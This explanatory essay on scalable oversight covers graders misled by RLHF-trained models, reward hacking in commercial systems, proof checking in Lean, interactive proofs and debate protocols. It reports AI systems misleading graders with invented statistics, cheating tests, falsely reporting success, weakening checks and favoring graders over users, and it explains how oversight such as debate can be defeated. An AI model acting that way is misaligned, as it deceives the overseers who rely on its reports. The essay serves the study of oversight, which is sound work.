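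Training the model raised graders' approval of its outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setting, but barely changed how many were correct. Wen and colleagues report that the graders' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they approved, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS.

| Training reward | False positive rate before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
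| QuALITY: reward model trained on human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY: reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS: program passes the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

These are rises in percentage points, so on QuALITY the graders approved 41 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 65 afterward. The figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the difference. An output counted as approved if the grader was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

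The error rate over all outputs also rose, from 42.9% to 58.5% in the first QuALITY setting. A coin toss would have been wrong 50% of the time, so these verdicts were worse than none, even without counting the harm from wrong approvals.

Before training, the QuALITY model often defended wrong answers with arguments that contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent but used invented statistics or real passages taken out of context. Training also made wrong programs harder to read, which pushed graders to rely on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test a grader wrote. Wen and colleagues had used two simple tests as the reward, after noticing in a pilot that people check programs with a few simple tests. The programming model learned to exploit the weakness of such tests, and this also worked on the graders, who had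 no part in the training.

### A challenge to the result

The QuALITY figures need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model had no access to the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

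Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one setting, the one with the general reward model, and switched to a newer language model that could take in a whole story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they reintroduced the cuts, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not get worse as the reward rose.

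Wen and colleagues defend the original design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They point out that cutting long texts is common in training software, and say that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate graders who have no time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues have the stronger argument, because although that is fair to study, the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the cuts.

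However, they did not repeat the human grading or rerun the other two settings. In the programming setting, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

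The 24-point rise is a poor estimate of what ordinary training does, because it comes from an extreme case in which the source of the reward lacked the story, the one document that could settle the question. If anything, that makes the result more relevant to when an overseer should decline to judge. Neither version of the training taught the model to answer correctly when the reward could not depend on the story, but the same kind of training worked once the story was restored.

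### Current models and their graders

Most of the newer evidence concerns AI graders and automatic tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training models against small AI judges while a much larger model, treated as the gold standard, scored the same outputs. Every trained model eventually earned very high rewards from its own judge. When that judge scored outputs directly, the scores from the larger model fell to a very low level. When the judge reasoned in writing first, those scores reached a higher peak but still declined as training went on. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks the same kind of decline by measuring how well a frozen judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

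*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases from recent commercial models. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI. In one case, OpenAI used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona, and the reward model happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned them more, OpenAI used some of those outputs to train further models, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins excessively. Training had amplified a systematic error in the scoring. People noticed because anyone can recognize a goblin, but a subtle legal mistake that raised scores in the same way would have been much harder to see.

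Other cases look more deliberate. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave the model o3 extra training on what users, developers and graders each preferred, then observed what it did when those preferences conflicted. It strongly favored the grader, and more so as training progressed. Transluce, a research group, examined records of real programming sessions and found high rates of AI agents overstating their success to users or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case.

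Automatic tests have the same problem. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had looked up a known solution instead of working it out. It isn't clear that more capable models exploit tests more. Cursor found that they mostly do, except for OpenAI's models, but Rogero also cites a benchmark on which more capable models did so less.

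None of these results gives a false positive rate for people grading a current model that has trained on their judgments. They are strong evidence that models learn to exploit graders, but they provide little evidence of how much worse human graders become.

### Which sandwiching results survive training

The discouraging results are the most likely to carry over to an AI trained on its overseers' approval. Recchia and colleagues' participants missed errors that nothing had shaped to fool them, and there is no reason to expect them to do better against errors that got through training because people like them approved. Training can still leave the overseer better off overall, since an AI that makes fewer errors gives its grader fewer to miss. Accuracy rose by 23 points in Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, but there the source of the reward could see the story.

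Cross-examination will probably stop working as models improve. It worked in Recchia and colleagues' first study because GPT-3.5 contradicted itself, and Wen and colleagues found that training removed this kind of clue. Recchia and colleagues expect more capable models to lack it too, because they may give consistent answers whether or not those answers are true.

Looking up quotations is still partly useful. An overseer who has the story can always establish that a quotation is fake, whatever the model has learned. But the trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiment also quoted real passages that were misleading, and a text search would show only that those passages appear in the story.

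Combining what a person and a model know helps as long as the person knows something the model doesn't, and people usually know what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandwiching experiment based on this. A user with no technical background wants a website, and the system asks them small multiple-choice questions about it before writing a specification. The user can answer "DontKnow" when a question is beyond them and "DontCare" when it doesn't matter to them. With GPT-5, the specifications met 67% of the user's hidden requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. Another AI model played most of the users, so the results may not hold for real customers.

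Zhou and colleagues also report that the users' responses worked as a training signal. This is plausible because users were never asked whether the code was correct. They are the authority on what the website should do, and they could decline questions about anything else.

### Would careful overseers do better?

These studies may mostly show that rushed non-experts grade poorly. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes for a passage that takes far longer to read. People without a time limit answer more than 93% of QuALITY questions correctly, compared with 49% for Bowman and colleagues' participants after five minutes. Some people in both Bowman's experiment and Recchia's small comparison group outscored the model by a wide margin. Recchia and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to expert judges, and a company deciding whether to release a dangerous system could presumably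 afford to hire experts.

Their second study is the best evidence against low effort as the explanation. The researchers recruited people who had done a trial version of the task conscientiously and gave them 20 minutes per question. The last 39 participants also earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, on up to 45 questions, and could take as long as they liked, though few went beyond 20 minutes. They scored 74 to 75%, no better than copying the AI, and their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. Extra effort didn't help Wen and colleagues' programmers either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet their error rate rose from 31% to 46%.

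Training can also use a very large number of verdicts, and nobody will pay a specialist to spend an afternoon on each. So the hurried grader is a fairly realistic model of how training labels are produced, though not of how release decisions are made.

The objection is still right where the overseer only needs time to read, so the timed QuALITY results understate what a careful person could do. But an overseer can't learn surgery in 20 minutes, and one who already knows surgery isn't less informed. A company that plans to rely on careful graders should measure their false positive rate with the materials and time they will have on the job.

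## Which answers can an overseer check without understanding them?

Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can still check a finished one by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once, without knowing how the solver got there. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei calls the gap between the effort of finding an answer and the effort of checking it the asymmetry of verification. When checking is much easier than solving, an overseer can judge work far beyond their own ability and has no reason to decline.

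Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Sometimes checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

Wei also points out that preparation can make answers easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition math problem, and running a good set of tests on a program is much quicker than reading it. Whoever writes the key or the tests has to understand the subject, but an overseer who doesn't can then use them thousands of times. The shop owner could pay a programmer for one afternoon to write tests for the customer script, then run those tests on every later version.

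Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. One condition is that the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible. This is hard to maintain because training can weaken the connection, as it did when Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted near misses.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Tasks range from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction Bowkis and colleagues take from the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. Proving a mathematical result is near the crisp end, and deciding what a research paper implies is near the fuzzy end. Only some fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that people make systematic errors when judging them.

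A fuzzy criterion alone is no reason for an overseer to decline a question. People can recognize a bus without a written rule, so an AI asked to draw one has no easier way to get their approval than to draw a bus.

Agreement among experts also doesn't guarantee that they are right. In the 19th century, physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues use this as an example of unreliable human judgment. A panel of those physicists would have graded answers about the aether consistently and wrongly, so an evaluator can't conclude that a task is crisp just because the graders agree.

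Some tasks that look crisp have fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment as crisp, which seems too generous. A programming competition comes with an automatic checker, but an experiment usually doesn't, and its code can run without errors while measuring the wrong thing. They partly concede this, noting that AI agents make many judgment calls while doing apparently crisp work. An agent that tests another AI for bad behavior, for example, has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds. An overseer might reasonably judge whether an experiment's code runs but decline to judge whether the experiment measures the right thing.

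### Why a task resists checking

A task can be hard to evaluate because its goal is unclear, or because the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about testing AI systems on realistic tasks, makes this distinction, and the two problems need different remedies.

If the goal is unclear, someone, often the overseer, has to settle it before expert checking can help. For example, only a shop owner can decide whether two people with the same name at the same address count as one customer, so it would be a mistake for the owner to decline that question.

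When the goal is clear but checking an answer takes many resources, the overseer can spend them, check a random sample, or wait for the outcome. Cunningham (2025) suggests in *LLM verification* that checking takes few resources when human judgment is the standard of truth and many when the truth depends on facts about the world. For example, it is easier to check whether a slogan sounds friendly than whether it sells more shoes.

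More grading of the same kind won't correct systematic misjudgment, so an overseer whose errors are systematic has to find someone with different knowledge or a different method, or decline to judge.

Claims about every possible case are also hard to check. One bad input shows that a script is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every bad input. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. An overseer who tests a hundred inputs learns little about the rest, and training on those hundred may leave all the faults in inputs the overseer didn't test. A mathematical proof avoids this problem because it can cover infinitely many cases in a finite number of steps.

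### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. Both companies had proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

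A Lean proof consists of a theorem stated in Lean's language and a fully detailed argument for it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

An overseer who can't follow any of a theorem's proof can still be right to accept the theorem if a computer has checked the proof. The overseer doesn't need to decline to judge it, even though the gap in ability is extreme.

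Until recently, most results took too much work to check in Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, recalls that big Lean projects used to need teams of volunteers, whereas AI can now write the Lean code. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can "blow up." According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was correct.

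Checking a proof in Lean also leaves people with far less to read. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. A file in the release lists twelve main theorems and the axioms each one uses. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. By contrast, when an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem in May 2026 that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, the company sent the proof to independent mathematicians to verify.

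### What the overseer still has to judge

Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. A commenter on Fortnow's post warned that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalized, since it is easy to make mistakes in definitions. Suppose a formal version of the 3-SAT result defined a "step" so loosely that a machine could do any amount of work in one. The theorem would be trivial to prove and Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would have no bearing on real computers.

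Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Lean did verify the weaker theorem, but a reader who saw only the word "verified" would have been wrong about which theorem that was. Anthropic used AI models rather than a mechanical check to compare its Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the same models had written the proof. If those models share a misunderstanding of the problem, the comparison would probably miss it. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) also says that people still have to check the formal statement.

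A complexity theorist can do that in an afternoon, but the shop owner can't do it at all. The proof has replaced a long question with a short one that the shop owner also can't judge. They should still decline, but passing the question to someone who can read the statement now takes much less work.

The kernel can also be wrong, though rarely. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report on July 28.

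Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that the false proof also passed a second, independently written checker called Nanoda. Using several checkers helps because a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, according to a presentation from Lean (2026). Here the two checkers agreed, so there was no disagreement to expose the bugs. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the same proof could exploit both. Two separately written checkers will rarely make the same accidental mistake, but they offer much less protection against someone searching for a proof that gets past both.

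Another commenter on Fortnow's post had the impression that such bugs show up only in adversarial examples, and that a wrongly coded statement is the more likely failure. That is reassuring for a mathematician using Lean to check honest work, but less so when a model is rewarded in training for proofs that Lean accepts, because training can then lead the model to those adversarial examples.

### Tests cover less than proofs

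Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it provides no direct evidence about other inputs. The customer script could pass fifty tests and still delete one customer whenever two share a name, if no test includes such a pair.

An AI can also pass tests without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected results. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts, according to the developers' own figures, which Bowkis and colleagues cite. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems overselling their work and hiding problems, mostly on larger or harder tasks and on tasks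 that aren't straightforward to check, where an overseer most needs an honest report.

A failed test is much better evidence than a passed one, because a program that fails a correct test must have a fault, while a program that passes may still have a fault that nobody tested for. A shop owner with a handful of tests could reject any script that fails one and decline to judge the rest.

Software that has been proved correct can still have bugs that the proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* discusses lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It had two such bugs. One involved a property that nobody had specified, and the other was in the code that Lean programs run on.

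### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

Many claims AI systems make have no formal proof, but an overseer may still be able to check parts of them. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed treating a person's questions to a model as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. The AI is the prover and the person is the verifier.

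The running example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Before asking any questions, the organizer lists everything that must hold, such as that Lee's keynote doesn't overlap with Lee's panel. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each round has at least a 1/100 chance of finding it, whatever the AI replies.

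Let $q$ now stand for the highest chance that a false claim passes one check, which is the false positive rate of that check. If this limit holds in every round, no matter what happened in earlier rounds, the chance that a false claim passes $k$ checks is at most

$$\underbrace{q \times q \times \cdots \times q}_{k} = q^k.$$

With $q = 1/2$, ten checks let a false claim through less than once in a thousand times.

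An overseer can use Freivalds' check to test a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. If each has 100 rows and 100 columns, the ordinary method takes a million small multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes at most 30,000. The overseer picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones, computes $A(Br)$ and $Cr$, and compares them. If $C$ is right, they always match. If $C$ has a wrong entry in column $j$, changing the $j$th digit of $r$ changes the difference between the two results, so they can match for at most one of that digit's two values. A wrong $C$ therefore passes one check at most half the time, and passes five checks, each with a new random column, at most 1/32 of the time.

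Random checks work much less well for the schedule, since one conflict among 100 requirements gives $q = 0.99$. The schedule would pass 20 random checks 82% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 299 checks, or more than 300 if the organizer carries out only 90% of them correctly. A careful organizer who instead checked each requirement once would be certain to find the conflict within 100 checks. Random checks work better when a false claim is wrong in many places. If ten of the 100 requirements failed, 29 checks would be enough to get below 5%.

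Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes. If a person carries out each check correctly with probability $h$, the maximum chance that a false claim passes rises from $q$ to $1 - h(1-q)$. A longer review also gives a true claim more chances to fail by mistake. They compare the two ways of checking a matrix product, using assumed figures for human reliability. Multiplying everything out once accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time because of human error. Using Freivalds' check five times lowers that limit to 3.3%, but the chance of accepting a right product is then guaranteed to be at least 91.1%, down from 93.8%. They have not yet tested these results with people.

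### When the checks stop multiplying

The formula $q^k$ fails if passing one check makes a false claim more likely to pass the next. Suppose one false claim in ten rests on an error that the overseer can't see from any angle, and that each check passes the other nine 40% of the time. A single check then passes 46% of false claims. If the checks were independent, ten of them would pass only 0.04%. The true figure is

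$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4^{10} \approx 10\%.$$

Asking more questions would barely lower the figure, because nearly all the remaining false claims are ones the overseer can't detect. If an AI trains against this overseer, those claims are likely to become more common, and the figure would rise toward 100%.

The formula also fails if the AI influences which checks the overseer makes. An AI that chose which requirements to show the organizer could show the 99 that hold and leave out the conflict, making $q$ equal to 1. An AI that knew the column $r$ in advance could supply a wrong product that passes. So the organizer in Zhang and colleagues' example writes the list before the conversation starts and picks from it at random.

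Follow-up questions are a subtler problem, since the AI's answers can steer them away from the error. Zhang and colleagues let the organizer ask any follow-up questions, as long as each round has a set chance of being a random check from the list instead. The formula then counts only the random checks. If half the rounds are random, the organizer needs about twice as many rounds as with random checks alone.

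Without prescribed checks, a conversation offers no such guarantee. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one AI model questioned another and decided for itself when to accept an answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku may have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones by chance, but its acceptance was not useful evidence on those questions, and it should have declined to judge them. A stronger pair did better on the same exam, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 74% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

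### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues' protocol rejects a claim if a check fails or time runs out, and neither necessarily shows that the claim is false. In ordinary grading, too, an overseer can correctly reject an answer without finding what is wrong with it.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. They asked AI models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where, and scored the two answers separately. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. On difficult medical questions, the best model identified the flaw the experts had noted in 80% of the flawed solutions, while a single clinician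 did so in 34%.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the fault in 40% of them, and human programmers found it in 26%. Some may be ambiguous, since the experts often disagreed about them. But it also makes sense that people and models look less carefully for a fault in an argument when they accept its conclusion.

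A grader who rejects a faulty answer for the wrong reason still gives it the right label for training, but the same reason may not catch later faulty answers. If the grader rejected a script because its comments were badly written, the AI can learn to write better comments and leave the fault in place. Another person can also confirm a specific fault, for example by running the script on two customers with the same name. During training, graders could reject a script only when they find a fault that someone else can confirm, and give no verdict when they distrust a script but can't find a fault.

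## When does hearing both sides let a weaker judge decide?

A grader who can't find a fault in a script may still confirm one that someone else points out. The shop owner would never think to test the customer script on two people with the same name, but can run that test in a minute once a second AI suggests it. Debate relies on this difference between finding a fault and confirming one. How well it works depends on what the overseer lacks, because an opposing AI can make up for some gaps much better than others.

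### One small point at a time

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and the one the judge picks earns the reward. Either side can contest a single step of the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to evaluate a whole answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a company's software and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can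 settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

This can greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose an argument has a million steps. The defender states the result at the halfway point, the critic says which half contains the error, and they repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds, only one step is left to judge. Irving and colleagues state the advantage in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited time can directly answer questions in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes working out who wins many board games under perfect play.

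"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which two competing AIs chose. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Debate assumes that telling the truth is easier for an AI than lying, according to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). That is believable for facts anyone can look up, since an opponent can expose a false claim. The paper leaves open whether it holds for other statements, and whether people can judge debaters far better than they are at persuasion and deception.

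### Flaws that nobody can find

Narrowing an argument down to one step works only if the critic can tell where the error is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happens when the critic can't, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a very large product of two primes isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one range contains a factor but not which one. If the critic picks a range without a factor, the judge correctly finds that it contains none, and the dishonest debater wins. If the critic picks a range with a factor, the debater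 divides it into ten smaller ranges.

The judge makes no mistake, yet the debate reaches the wrong answer. In this example, the judge could run the quick test. A long argument is harder to deal with when an expert has good reason to reject it but can't locate the faulty step. For instance, someone who knows physics can be sure that a design for a perpetual-motion machine fails and still need weeks to find out where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

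One remedy is to make the debater write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. In the programming example, the code's author would have to document every piece fully enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. This would require most of the effort that debate was meant to avoid.

### Putting odds on each claim

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose instead, doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. It has two roles and works as follows.

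1. The prover divides its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round before the last, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the smaller claims imply. In the last round, it compares the estimator's probability with the person's judgment. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was, but only if the prover correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low.

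Suppose one of the ten claims about ranges is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator is off by about one point. The prover gets almost no reward for an argument whose flaw nobody can find, whereas in the older kind of debate that argument won.

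Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can compete with any dishonest prover without vastly more computation if each claim splits into only a few smaller ones. Their general bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover can count on winning only under two conditions. The AI has to be able to answer all the smaller claims correctly, and the argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if the answer to each smaller claim changes with probability at most $\delta$, then

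$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\delta,$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies support it. Overturning that claim means discrediting a quarter of the favorable studies, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. By contrast, an argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right has $\rho = 10$, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

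The guaranteed reward depends heavily on stability. With $d$ levels of smaller claims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where the largest possible reward in the final round is 1. For three levels, that is 1/256 if $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 if $\rho = 10$. It could be hard to train a model on such a small reward.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it can't tell which of them are good. That is a cautious default for someone deciding whether to act, but in training it penalizes an honest AI whose only argument is unstable. Developers do get a warning sign that doesn't require gold labels. If the prover's average payoff stays below a known threshold, the AI is failing to find stable arguments that it can back up, and the overseer should decline that type of question.

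These guarantees are recent, and nobody has shown that they hold in practice. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full trial of the protocol with trained language models, on reasoning about long texts. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

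### A debater who can overrule the judge

Prover-estimator debate treats the person's final judgment as correct. The protocol in Irving's post for UK AISI allows for a judge who is wrong on up to a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob first chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions. He can then replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any other answer.

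If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives whatever Bob does with this power. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. An argument that depends on one answer fails, because Bob will mark that question. If Alice instead relies on the majority of 30 answers that all favor her, she still wins 20 to 10 after Bob reverses ten of them.

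This is a formal version of declining to judge. Bob reverses the judge's answers to the ten questions where doing so hurts Alice most, so nobody has to know which questions the judge would get wrong. This rule is stricter than giving no verdict on those questions. If Alice had 18 favorable answers and Bob could only delete ten, the other eight would still support her. Because he can reverse them, she loses 10 to 8.

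A rule that covers every question would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests making a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff every time keeps the answers consistent, and testing Cliff on random questions shows whether the rule marks too many. But Cliff has to work out in advance which answers will matter, which is hard.

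A commenter on the post raised what may be a worse problem with the limit on marked questions than the choice between the natural and the induced distribution. Suppose a judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the judge's possible answers concern that program, so Bob can rewrite all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the judge. Many questions that people want to settle are just as specific, and for those the protocol may amount to declining nearly everything. Someone suggested in reply raising $\varepsilon$ until the AI stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little. That would set the limit by how high it can go while the AI stays useful, and the judge's real error rate could be higher.

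### A missing text and a missing skill

The first experiments with human debaters used short stories from the QuALITY dataset and hid the story from the judge. Kenton and colleagues recount that debates of one or two turns didn't make judges more accurate, but longer ones with skilled debaters did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) then reported gains in judge accuracy with AI debaters. These debaters could quote the story, and a tool verified their quotations.

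These results show that debate can help when the judge lacks information the debaters have. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether it also helps when the judge is less capable than the debaters, using AI judges and nine sets of questions. When the judge lacked an article, debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone. Giving the judge the article worked even better, so an overseer who lacks only a document, and has time to read it, should ask for it. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge already had all the material, debate helped a little or not at all.

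Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy. Debate did better on every set of questions, but that was an easy comparison, because the consultant had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. In a more realistic version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and the judge found it equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. In the approval rule, this means $t$ and $f$ were equal, so approval carried no information. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less likely to accept right answers and much better at spotting wrong ones.

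This matters for training because an AI that sincerely believes something false will argue for it as well as it can. If nobody argues the other side, the judge has nothing to weigh that argument against, so training would reinforce the mistake.

### What a critic has to add

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried to explain the mixed results. In their version of debate, one AI answers a question, a critic can agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. In their version of consultancy, the AI defends its answer without a critic. Neither AI has to argue for an answer it considers wrong, and the judge sees the whole problem. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids.

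| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater's score alone | Judge's score alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
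| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The last column uses macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Debate helped three of the five pairs, although the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate could help despite a wide gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but the critic made it a much better judge of solutions.

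Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers. Those judges also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Because the same two pairs lacked both conditions, the experiment doesn't establish whether either condition would be enough by itself. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern comes from only five pairs.

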